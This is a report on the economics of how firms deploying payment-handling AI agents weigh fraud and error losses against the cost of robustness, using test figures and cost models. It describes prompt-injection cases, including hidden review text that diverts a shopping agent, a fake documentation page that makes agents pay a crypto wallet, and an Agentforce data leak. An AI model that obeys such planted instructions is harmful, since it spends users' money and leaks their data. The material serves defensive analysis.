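# How deployers' loss tolerance shapes investment in the robustness of AI agents

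## What does it mean for a firm to tolerate losses from its AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with little or no human approval of each step. Firms now let agents buy goods, issue refunds and pay invoices. Some of that money is lost because people trick the agents or because the agents make mistakes on their own. The firm that uses an agent, called its deployer, can spend money to prevent these losses or accept them. Loss tolerance is the deployer's willingness to accept them. The deployer does not always pay for these losses, so tolerating them is not an ordinary business decision.

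Suppose a man asks the agent in a shopping app to replace his broken dehumidifier and sets a limit of 400 dollars. The agent reads a page of product reviews, including a paragraph that an affiliate marketer has hidden from human visitors. According to this paragraph, the model the man wants is under recall and shopping assistants must order a particular bundle of air filters instead. The marketer earns a commission on every bundle. The agent orders the filters for 400 dollars from a real shop, which ships them the same afternoon, but they don't fit anything the man owns.

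Six parties might end up paying. The user might keep the filters and swallow the cost. The deployer, here the company behind the shopping app, might refund him to keep his custom. The model developer, which trained the AI model that the app runs on, might owe the deployer something under their contract. The merchant might take the filters back, or lose the sale to a chargeback, which is the reversal of a card payment after a dispute. The card issuer, meaning the bank that gave the man his card, might write the sum off because arguing would cost more. And the merchant's own bank, which collects card payments for the shop, is next in line if the shop has gone bust by the time the dispute arrives. (The marketer ought to pay, but probably nobody will ever find him.)

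US law gives software no legal personhood (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026), so a court cannot order an AI agent to pay damages, and the loss has to fall on a person or a company. Card and consumer rules partly determine which one. Much of the question was still open in June 2026, when Courtney Robinson of the open finance platform Akoya told an industry panel that liability was "being negotiated company to company" (Kahn, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, 2026).

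### Attacks and errors

What happened to the man with the dehumidifier is called a prompt injection. Someone placed text where an agent would read it, so that the agent followed the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a real campaign that the security company Zscaler found on the open web. The attackers built a fake documentation page for a Python library and pushed it up the search results. Text on the page instructed any AI agent working on a coding task to buy a bogus 3-dollar licence key to clear an error, and gave it steps for paying the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet.

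The trick works because an agent can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from the other text it reads. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent looks at a page, picks an action, looks at the result and picks again, basing each choice on a running record of the user's request, its actions so far and everything it has read. Since the request and the web pages sit in the same record, a plainly worded sentence in a product review can be enough to divert the agent. An attacker can do this without breaking into anything, by writing where a marketplace already lets strangers write, such as in reviews, ratings and sellers' product descriptions.

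Adversarial robustness is how well an agent keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. It includes resistance to prompt injection, but an agent can also fall for scams designed for people. In 2025 the security company Guardio used a website builder to produce a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt, then sent Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. The test, described in Guardio's *Scamlexity*, involved no hidden instructions. On some runs Comet stopped and asked the human to finish the checkout, but on several others it filled in the saved address and card details without asking, according to The Hacker News' *Experts Find AI Browsers Can Be Tricked* (2025). Models have improved a great deal since then, but in late November 2026 CBS News warned in *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) that agents often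 cannot tell a copied shop from the real one.

An agent error, by contrast, is a harmful action that an agent takes without being attacked. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so nothing looks wrong in the payment system.

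Banks find it hard to tell an agent's mistake from an attack. Both arrive as a complaint about a charge from a shop that did its job, and the customer may not know why the agent bought what it bought. WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* lists possible complaints: an overspend, a wrong item, or a customer who denies having authorised the purchase. The difference matters more for prevention. A deployer can measure how often its agent misreads requests and budget for that. But an attacker profits from the failure, and can take a sentence that works on one user's agent and try it on everyone else's. A low loss rate last month is therefore weaker evidence about next month when attackers are involved.

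### Three kinds of deployer

Whose money is at risk depends on what the agent is for. Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that can issue refunds and vouchers. The people who try to trick it will mostly be customers or people posing as customers. One might falsely claim that a parcel never came, and another might paste in a fake approval from a manager. Wrongly granted refunds come out of the shop's own account, so the shop directly bears most of the loss from them. It loses much less when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, because that loss falls on the customer.

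A platform that offers a shopping agent is in a different position because the money belongs to the user and the goods belong to a merchant. OpenAI, the prominent case, trains its own models, so it is both model developer and deployer, whereas a small shopping app that rents a model is only a deployer. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes an arrangement that OpenAI and the card network Visa announced in June 2026. Users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants the agent may use and decide when it must ask them first, while Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchants, and Wagman notes that the company took no cut of purchases when its payment product launched. The platform would therefore gain or lose very little of the 400 dollars.

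A company may also use a purchasing agent to pay its own suppliers. *Agent支付时代加速到来！WAIC现场直击* (涂, 2026) summarises a white paper on such agents from the payments firm Sunrate and the card network Mastercard. Staff have traditionally checked overseas suppliers' accounts by hand and compared contracts with invoices. The agent reads invoices in many formats, matches them to purchase orders, and recommends a payment route and when to exchange currency. After a compliance check, it triggers the payment if the sum is within its authorised limit, then reconciles the books. The obvious attack is a forged invoice. If the attack works, the deployer loses its own money, and a genuine supplier may still be waiting to be paid. Sunrate's chief AI technology officer told the reporter that its system sends high-risk transactions to a human team for review.

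### How much money agents handle in late 2026

A person still approves most agent payments. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan, and requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that consumers were shopping with AI but not yet letting agents control payment (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). On its October earnings call, Visa also described few agent transactions so far, with more promising signs in payments between businesses (Hobart-Williams, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin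 transactions*, 2026).

CBS News, however, reports that millions of Americans have agents buy things for them. Both accounts can be true if most of those people still complete the purchase themselves.

Volumes are larger in China. Alipay, Ant Group's payment app, had processed more than 300 million AI payments by the end of June 2026, according to 新华社's *当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The report says agent payments worldwide are still at an assisted stage, in which a human confirms the final payment. That is starting to change. In September, according to 李's *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单* (2026), Alipay said the number of purchase tasks it handled for agents had grown sevenfold in five months, and it presented features that let an agent order on its own once a price falls below the user's target or an item comes back into stock. OpenAI also expects its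 users to delegate more over time.

The approval step protects against fraud, and the deployer doesn't pay for it. If the shopping app had shown the man a picture of air filters and asked for his thumbprint, he would quite likely have noticed something was wrong, though he might have tapped without looking, as people do. Once he approves an instruction in advance instead of each purchase, that check disappears, and protection against fraud depends on whatever robustness the deployer has paid for.

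### Capacity, willingness and insulation

Suppose engineers at the shopping app know that hidden text can redirect their agent, but the company leaves it unchanged. An outsider would say the company tolerates the losses, which could mean any of three things.

Tolerating losses could mean having the *capacity* to bear them. Ten thousand orders like the one for the filters would cost 4 million dollars, which a large firm can lose without much trouble. Capacity depends on the firm's balance sheet, so a firm can have it even if it never has to pay for the losses.

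Tolerating losses could mean *willingness* to bear them, where the company pays for the losses itself and has worked out that prevention would cost more. Suppose one order in 2,000 goes wrong and each failure costs 400 dollars, an average loss of 20 cents an order. If the only remedy is a human checker who costs a dollar an order, the company is 80 cents an order better off without the checker, even when it pays for every loss.

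Tolerating losses could also mean *insulation*, where somebody else pays. If the app's terms leave the man with his filters, or if the shop takes the chargeback, the 20 cents never shows up in the company's accounts, so even a remedy costing one cent an order looks like waste to the company. The deployer's *loss share* is the fraction of the total harm from its agent's failures that the deployer pays for. The *external loss* is the part that falls on other people and that the deployer does not compensate.

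Deployers are rarely fully insulated from the losses their agents cause. A customer who feels cheated may leave, but he may also blame someone other than the deployer. Matt Maher, who runs a technology research firm, told the June panel that if an agent bought him an unwanted blazer from the clothing chain Gap, he would complain to Gap and expect a refund, regardless of the terms and conditions. Another panellist, Ben Leventhal of the restaurant rewards company Blackbird Labs, expected merchants to bear the fraud risk for now, as they already do for most online card purchases. If he is right, a platform whose agent buys from those merchants is partly insulated, whether the platform is rich or poor.

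These three conditions affect spending on robustness differently. Capacity alone gives a firm no reason to spend less, because a rich firm that pays for its agent's failures still gains by preventing the ones that are cheap to prevent. A lack of capacity is more worrying, because a judgment-proof firm, one whose assets are smaller than the harm it may cause, cannot pay in full whatever the law demands. Willingness does lower spending, but possibly to a sensible level. Insulation lowers it even when prevention would cost much less than the harm. A big platform may well have the capacity to pay and also be insulated, which makes it easy to attribute its low spending to its wealth when the cause is its contracts. A start-up with three months of cash can be just as insulated if its terms of service are well drafted.

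### What counts as too little protection

Underinvestment means spending less on protection than would minimise the sum of protection costs and all losses, including those the firm doesn't bear. By this standard the shopping app is right to do without its one-dollar checker, because a dollar of checking would prevent at most 20 cents of harm, whoever would have paid for it. If a screening tool cost 5 cents an order and stopped half the losses, it would prevent 10 cents of harm per order, so leaving it out would be underinvestment. A company that pays for all the losses will want the tool, but one that pays for none of them has no financial reason to buy it.

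The relevant losses include those that fall on others besides the user. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planted review that steers an agent towards one product. The user may get an acceptable purchase and never complain, but competing sellers have lost a sale and the marketplace's rankings have become a little less trustworthy. A deployer that counted only refund requests would record no loss.

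A firm can deploy a vulnerable agent without having underinvested in its robustness. When Zscaler ran its own agent on 26 different AI models against the websites it had found, four of the models made the fraudulent payment. This shows that the attack can work, but judging whether a firm spends too little on defence also requires knowing how often deployed agents meet such pages, how much they lose when they do (the licence key cost 3 dollars), what a defence would cost and how many of the losses it would prevent. The cost of a defence includes the legitimate purchases it blocks.

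An absence of losses doesn't show that a firm spends enough on robustness. Few agents make payments on their own yet, so attackers have had little to steal, and an agent that would fall for the first competent attack may not have faced one.

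## How easily are money-handling agents tricked, and what does protection cost?

Most evidence about the robustness of money-handling agents comes from tests. Researchers plant instructions where an agent will read them, then count how often the agent follows them. By autumn 2026, the best models followed planted instructions well under 1% of the time on standard tests, but attackers who could practise and adapt succeeded far more often.

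### Test results from September 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. It selected 1,804 entries that worked on many models and made them into a benchmark with 37 scenarios. Each attack is meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

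In results that Anthropic published in September for its model Claude Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the other developers' models, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest. Extra filters probably don't explain the gap, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection.

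With 15 attempts, attackers never succeeded against Fable 5.1 when it worked through software tools, but they succeeded 4.1% of the time when it clicked around a screen as a person would. An agent that pays through a dedicated payment tool may therefore be safer than one that fills in checkout pages, though this result covers only one model and the benchmark doesn't report payments separately.

Anthropic also ran tests in which an attacker tries each task many times. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1. The safeguards are probes, which inspect whatever a tool or web page returns before the model acts on it. The browser test also uses a filter on the agent's own actions as a safeguard.

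| Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser, 110 test environments | 10 each | 2.64% | 0% |
| Desktop screen, 14 tasks | 200 each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, original automated attacker, 40 tasks | 200 each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker, 40 tasks | 200 each | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The coding figures mostly reflect the robustness of the older Claude Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's filters pass requests that look like hacking to the older model. Every success by the stronger attacker came against Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A shopping agent would trigger those filters less often, but older models still accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test. A firm that rents the newest model can therefore get the robustness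 of an older one.

OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Failures fell from about one attack in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI also used this kind of attacker to train the model, so the score is weaker evidence of how well it resists new kinds of attack. The two companies use different attacks, so the 0.21% failure rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figures.

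For a shop's refund agent, attacks that a customer types straight into the chat are more relevant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) put the failure rate of GPT-5.6's predecessor at about 0.05% for these direct attacks, against 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect ones. The low rate for direct attacks doesn't cover customers who falsely claim that a parcel never came, because the tests only count injected instructions.

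### What a persistent attacker can do

A fixed test set contains known attacks, often found against older models. Developers can train on similar attacks. The test also stays the same when a defence changes, whereas a human attacker looks at what failed and tries something else.

In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, an early example, 839 participants wrote 208,095 distinct attack prompts, or about 248 each, to try to trick an AI email assistant. According to a newsletter from TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, models that had done well on fixed tests did much worse against the participants.

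Models have improved a lot since then, but stronger attackers can still succeed far more often than weaker ones. A firm that sees results only for a weak attacker may therefore think its agent is quite safe when it isn't. On the 40 coding tasks, Gray Swan's original automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on the same tasks.

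Attackers also gain from trying again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests of an earlier Anthropic model, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, those last two rates would be 38% and 99%. The reported rates are lower, which suggests that attacks on some tasks almost always fail while attacks on others succeed within a few attempts, so an attacker does well to move on to an easier target.

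Repeated attempts help attackers less against the newest models, at least in some settings. In February 2026, an attacker working through a desktop screen beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.8% of single attempts and 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was still 57.1%. In the September test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only two of 14 tasks after 200 attempts at each. Coding remained much more vulnerable. Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks, compared with 38 without probes.

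Fixed tests can also flatter a model simply by being small. The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts beat Opus 5 2.0% of the time in Gray Swan's benchmark when the model came out. Anthropic later added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the results it reports, and the figure rose to 4.8%. (It also began counting answers from the older fallback models, so the benchmark's growth may not explain the whole rise.)

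Anthropic argues that its repeated-attack tests are harsher than real life. The attacker trains on the same tasks used in the test, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every failed attempt. This argument is reasonable for an agent that pays invoices inside a company, where one odd invoice may alert the accounts department. It's less convincing for a shopping agent that anyone can subscribe to, because an attacker can test the attack on his own account and publish the hidden text only once it works.

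### Attacks outside the laboratory

The fake documentation page that Zscaler found was one of many traps on the open web. Google scanned billions of web pages and found that malicious injected text had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to TinyFish. The security company Forcepoint found hidden instructions aimed at PayPal payments and the keys that give access to software services. Several unrelated websites used the same templates, which suggests that attackers share tools. These findings don't show how many agents followed the malicious instructions or how much money anyone lost.

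Google's threat-intelligence team thinks attacks have been crude partly because hijacked agents often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions, so hijacking one wasn't worth much. As agents become more reliable, they become more useful to thieves as well as to their owners. Suppose a fraudulent purchase takes ten steps. A hijacked agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 11% of the purchases. One that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 90%, so the attacker earns about eight times as much from the same trick.

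Robustness makes attacks less profitable. Suppose a marketer spends 50 dollars planting hidden text, 10,000 shopping agents read it, one in a thousand obeys, and each resulting order earns him 40 dollars. He takes in 400 dollars. If developers cut the success rate to one in ten thousand, he takes in only 40 dollars and loses money. But if ten times as many agents then visit the page, the scheme is profitable again. Total losses can therefore keep growing even as better models make each agent less likely to fail.

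Losses may also arrive all at once, because many agents run on the same model. If a planted sentence works on that model, a deployer may see hundreds of bad orders in an afternoon after months with none.

### Making a successful attack less likely

A firm can protect itself by making its agent harder to trick or by limiting what a tricked agent can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, recommends doing both, because attempts to detect prompt injection will sometimes fail. A successful injection may do little harm if the agent has narrow permissions, but a great deal if it can reach a company's files and stored passwords.

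The simplest protection to buy is a more robust model. It helps against every kind of injection, including ones that no filter would catch, and it doesn't slow customers down or require anything of them. The cost is the difference between its price and that of the model the firm would otherwise have used. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 8 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) read and 40 dollars per million written, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the shopping app's agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000 for each order, the model fees come to 60 cents an order. In the earlier example, fraud and errors cost the app an average of 20 cents an order, so if a model costing 6 cents an order could do the shopping, the app wouldn't pay the extra 54 cents for robustness alone.

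A more expensive model isn't always more robust. *Claude Opus 5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, puts that model's price at half of Fable 5's. Yet in Anthropic's September results on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded 4.8% of the time in 15 attempts against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. In the desktop test, they succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 and 2.50% against Fable 5. A firm might therefore get more protection for less money if the cheaper model does the job as well, though it would still have to pay staff to test the replacement on its own tasks.

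Input screening is a separate check for suspicious instructions in whatever the agent reads. Its quality varies widely. In an earlier browser test, in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic found that its old safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. In the September desktop test, screening with probes made no difference for Fable 5.1 because attacks on it already succeeded so rarely.

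Screening takes computing time and slightly delays each step. Having Fable 5.2 reread a 10,000-token product page to look for hidden instructions would cost the firm 8 cents. A smaller model would be much cheaper. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, though it looks for misbehaviour by the model and not specifically for prompt injection. The company describes the computing cost as significant but gives no figure.

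False alarms may cost a shop more than the computing does. If a filter wrongly blocks one honest order in 200, and the shop would have made a 20-dollar profit on each blocked order, it loses an average of 10 cents per order, half the average loss from fraud and errors in the example. Anthropic's prompt-injection results include how many attacks the probes stop but not how many harmless pages they flag, and a shop would need both numbers to decide whether to use them.

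### Limiting what a successful attack can take

Narrow permissions work even when an attacker's text tricks the agent. The Forum's brief uses a rule of thumb that some security engineers call the "lethal trifecta". An agent becomes dangerous when it can reach private data, read text written by strangers and send messages to the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one blocks the theft. Some developers offer a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without its user's passwords. The agent can still compare products in this mode, but it may not be able to buy them.

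That lost convenience is often the main drawback of narrow permissions. A business agent that must ask for access each time it updates a calendar saves its owner much less work. Somebody also has to maintain the permissions. O'Reilly describes a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in an ordinary web form, and the agent would send customer data to an outside address when an employee later asked it to process the form. Salesforce had a list of trusted addresses to prevent this, but one had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars.

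Spending caps are cheaper and easier to understand. In O'Reilly's example, a purchasing agent may pay only registered suppliers, may approve at most 50,000 dollars per invoice and needs human approval above 10,000. If an attacker tricks the agent into approving an invoice for 1.2 million dollars, ordinary software compares the amount with the limit and blocks the payment. Clever wording makes no difference because this software never reads the attacker's text.

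The check costs almost nothing to run, but the agent must submit each payment as a form with separate fields for supplier and amount. If the agent wrote "please pay Acme" instead, another AI model would have to interpret the sentence, and the attacker could try to fool that model too. The software should also compare the amount with the company's own records, since the attacker may have written the invoice.

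A cap still lets through any attack that stays below it. The man with the dehumidifier had set a limit of 400 dollars and lost all of it. A fraudster who learns of the 10,000-dollar threshold will send invoices for 9,900, and a hundred of those add up to 990,000 dollars with no human review. A limit on the total per day or per supplier prevents most of these losses, but it also holds up genuine orders in a busy week, and somebody then has to release them by hand.

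A more thorough approach is to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Database software solved a similar problem by handling commands and data separately. Language models mix the two, so engineers have to build the separation around the model. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted programming language, so a hidden sentence in a web page can't add a step to it. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any step that breaks the firm's rules.

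According to TinyFish, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with provable security. An unprotected agent would also have failed some of the other 23%, so the protection accounts for only part of that gap. A firm that deploys CaMeL also has to write the rules and rebuild its agent around them, which takes engineers' time. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover every way of tricking the agent. If a shopper asks for the best dehumidifier under $400, the agent has to rely on strangers' reviews to choose one. CaMeL can make sure that it buys one dehumidifier within the limit, but it can't tell whether the reviews were honest.

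Human confirmation catches many mistakes that other protections miss, including an agent's own errors. But the Forum warns that people may ignore these requests or approve them without reading, which leaves only an illusion of oversight. People also have little chance of checking several agents that work at the same time and influence one another. Confirmation works best when requests are rare enough that people still read them, which is why O'Reilly's example requires it only above 10,000 dollars.

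If checking an order takes 15 seconds and the user's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, each confirmation costs the user about 8 cents. The deployer loses money when the request to confirm makes buyers abandon their purchases. If one buyer in a hundred does so, and each lost sale would have earned the deployer 20 dollars, the request costs the deployer 20 cents per order, as much as all the fraud and errors in the example. That abandonment rate is invented, and a real deployer would have to measure its own by showing the request to some customers and not to others.

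### What extra spending buys

The test results suggest that a firm gains a lot from its first good safeguards and sometimes nothing from adding more. In the browser test, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero, so another filter could not have lowered it further. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, 12.80% of attempts still succeeded, so more safeguards could have helped. A firm can't know whether it would benefit from more safeguards without attacking its own agent, and that testing also costs money.

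TinyFish argues that the industry spends nearly all of its defence money on models because developers can publish a lower attack rate. A redesign like CaMeL is harder to measure and to sell. TinyFish sells agent services, so it isn't neutral, but the published evidence does look lopsided. Anthropic and OpenAI give attack rates to two decimal places. The Forum's brief covers protections at every level of an agent but doesn't put a price on any of them. None of these documents gives the cost of screening an order, the number of honest purchases that a filter blocks, or the number of customers who abandon a purchase when asked to confirm it. So a firm can't use them to work out how much fraud another dollar of protection would prevent.

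Even with those prices, a deployer would need to know how often its agent is attacked. Suppose a safeguard cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 1%, and each successful attack costs $400. The safeguard then saves an average of $36 per attacked order. If one order in 10,000 is attacked, the safeguard is worth about a third of a cent per order, and hardly any firm would bother with it. If one in 100 is attacked, it's worth 36 cents per order, and a firm that paid for its own losses would be foolish to go without it.

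## How much fraud and error does it pay a firm to accept?

A firm that pays for every loss its agent causes still has no reason to prevent them all. It should spend more on protection only while the next dollar saves more than a dollar of losses. Economists call this a marginal rule because it depends on what the next dollar saves, not on the firm's total losses. A shop that loses a million dollars a year to fraud may be right to spend no more if its best remaining safeguard costs 50,000 dollars and would save 40,000, while a shop that loses only 10,000 may be wrong to stop if a 500-dollar fix would halve its losses.

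### Turning honest customers away

The finance writer Patrick McKenzie applies this rule to purchases with stolen cards in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022). He imagines a newly hired director of fraud proposing a target to the chief executive. A target of zero would be as silly as a marketing budget of zero, because measures that stop fraudsters also get in the way of honest customers. For example, a shop that insisted on shaking hands with every new customer would keep out foreign fraud gangs, but it would also lose nearly all its potential customers.

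Real shops make smaller versions of this choice. Asking for a billing address helps a shop check that the buyer owns the card, but extra fields at checkout almost always lose some sales. Letting people buy without an account brings in more sales but also more fraud, because the shop has no history to judge them by. In a later podcast, *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, McKenzie credits the idea to Dan Davies, whose book *Lying for Money* describes fraud as "an equilibrium quantity". Davies means that the amount of fraud in an economy depends on how much checking people choose to do.

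McKenzie adds that shops sensibly trust a customer of ten years more than a stranger, which makes such a customer's account worth stealing. An AI agent that buys through the account gets the same trust, so a hijacked agent may pass checks that would stop a stranger with a stolen card.

A false decline is a genuine order that a merchant or bank refuses because it suspects fraud. For *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends*, Mattei and Inhofe (2024) of the research firm Datos Insights surveyed 200 American and British online merchants and put average false declines at 1.51% of sales. They forecast that in 2026 merchants worldwide would lose 231 billion dollars of sales to false declines, about six times the 38 billion lost to fraud. *False Declines*, a page from SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, puts the 2025 losses at 213 billion dollars from false declines and about 56 billion from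 fraud.

These ratios overstate the cost of false declines, because a lost sale costs the merchant only the profit on it. If merchants keep 10 cents of each dollar they take, refusing 231 billion dollars of good orders costs them about 23 billion dollars in profit, which is less than the forecast fraud. But a false decline can also cost the merchant later orders. Signifyd's *How to Measure and Reduce Ecommerce False Declines* reports that customers with at least three earlier orders placed 65% fewer orders after a false decline, and 27% of them didn't come back. Signifyd sells a remedy for false declines, so it has a reason to stress their cost.

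The newest survey suggests that false declines are still common. In the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, merchants said they rejected 5.2% of orders on suspicion of fraud, and 65% put their false-positive rate between 2% and 10%. If these false-positive rates are percentages of all orders, as Signifyd reads them, a large share of rejected orders are genuine.

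Few merchants know how often they wrongly decline sales. Mattei and Inhofe found that 53% of merchants believed they wrongly declined less than 1% of sales, but only 34% did. These errors are harder to notice than fraud because a refused customer usually just leaves, while fraud produces a chargeback that someone has to handle. Some merchants measure their error rate by approving a few orders that look fraudulent and seeing whether they result in chargebacks.

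AI agents will probably make false declines more common for a while. Signifyd warns that an agent's fast orders across unrelated product categories can look just like orders from a hijacked account to an older fraud filter. A merchant that tightens its filters against hijacked agents will therefore also reject some agents that are doing what their users asked.

### When to accept a doubtful order

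A merchant can work out how much risk of fraud to accept on a single order. If an order sells for 100 dollars with a profit margin of *m* dollars, the goods cost the merchant 100 − *m*. If the buyer is honest, the merchant earns *m*. If the buyer is a fraudster, the merchant returns the 100 dollars, loses the goods and pays a 20 dollar dispute fee, for a net loss of 120 − *m*.

Let *p* be the chance that the order is fraudulent. Accepting it pays if the expected profit exceeds the expected loss:

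(1 − *p*) × *m* > *p* × (120 − *m*)

This simplifies to *p* < *m*/120. A software company with a margin of 80 dollars should accept the order unless the chance of fraud is above 67%. A shop selling games consoles at a margin of 5 dollars should refuse it if the chance is above about 4%. Each fraud costs the shop 115 dollars, so it needs 23 honest sales to make up for one.

This explains McKenzie's observation that high-margin businesses accept more fraud. He contrasts sellers of software and streaming, whose margins often exceed 90%, with sellers of Apple hardware, who may hold a first order until someone has spoken to the buyer. The 67% applies only to the most doubtful order that the software company should take. Most of its customers are honest, so its overall fraud rate could still be 1% or less. (It also has to stay within the card networks' limits on disputes.)

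These limits depend heavily on the cost of a dispute. Merchants told the Merchant Risk Council that resolving a case of first-party misuse, in which a customer disputes a purchase they actually made, cost them 82 dollars on average. Using 82 dollars instead of the 20-dollar fee lowers the software company's limit from 67% to 44%, and the console shop's from about 4% to under 3%.

Future sales, by contrast, raise the limit. Suppose a regular customer would have placed ten more orders with the console shop, and a false decline cuts that by 65%, as in Signifyd's figures. Refusing him costs the shop $32.50 in future profit as well as $5 today. The shop should accept his order unless the chance of fraud is above 25%.

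The company behind the shopping app can use the same reasoning to decide whether to let its agent complete a purchase. If it earns 8 dollars on a 400-dollar order and refunds the customer in full when the agent makes a mistake, it should let the agent proceed as long as the chance of failure is below about 2%. In the earlier example, the agent fails on one order in 2,000, which is far below that limit, so the company should let almost every order through. It should still stop an individual order if, for example, the agent has just read a page with hidden text and suddenly tries to buy air filters.

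### How much protection to buy

A firm deciding whether to accept an order takes its current protection as given. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model of how much protection to buy. The model starts with three numbers: the probability *t* of an attack, the probability *v* that the attack succeeds with the firm's present protection, and the loss λ if it succeeds. If an attack is 50% likely this year, would succeed 40% of the time and would cost 5 million dollars, the expected loss is *t* × *v* × λ, or 1 million dollars.

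The firm can spend an extra amount *z*, which lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). It chooses the *z* that minimizes spending plus expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the probability of success by less than the dollar before, and that no amount brings it to zero. The best *z* is therefore where one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

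They also make some assumptions that matter more for AI agents. They assume that attackers try equally often however well the firm protects itself, and that the firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000. They also assume that there are no start-up costs, no catastrophic losses, and no links between the risks to different systems.

Now suppose the company behind the shopping app refunds every customer and so bears every loss. Without further protection, it would lose *L* = 1,000,000 dollars a year. Spending *z* dollars a year on protection cuts this to *L*/(1 + *z*/*k*), where *k* = 100,000, so the first 100,000 dollars halves the losses. This is one of the curves that Gordon and Loeb use.

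| Yearly spending on protection | Remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $216,000 | $316,000 | $532,000 |
| $300,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 |
| $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

The next dollar of spending saves (*L*/*k*)/(1 + *z*/*k*)² dollars. That saving falls to one dollar when 1 + *z*/*k* equals the square root of *L*/*k*, which is √10 here, or about 3.16. The firm therefore does best to set its spending, *z*, at about $216,000, which leaves about $316,000 in losses.

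Accepting those losses keeps the company's total cost as low as possible, so it is not underinvesting, even though it loses more to fraud than it spends on preventing it. Preventing half of the remaining losses would save 158,000 dollars but cost another 316,000.

If the business grew until its losses without protection reached $4 million, the best amount to spend on protection would rise to about $532,000 and the accepted losses to about $632,000. The accepted losses rise because the business handles more orders, and the calculation doesn't use the company's wealth.

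Wealth can still affect spending indirectly, through risk aversion. Gordon and Loeb note that a risk-averse firm would spend more than a risk-neutral one. A start-up that one bad year could bankrupt might reasonably pay 50,000 dollars to prevent an expected loss of 40,000, while a large company could accept the risk. The large company's capacity to absorb losses lowers its spending, but only to the level that minimises the sum of spending and expected losses.

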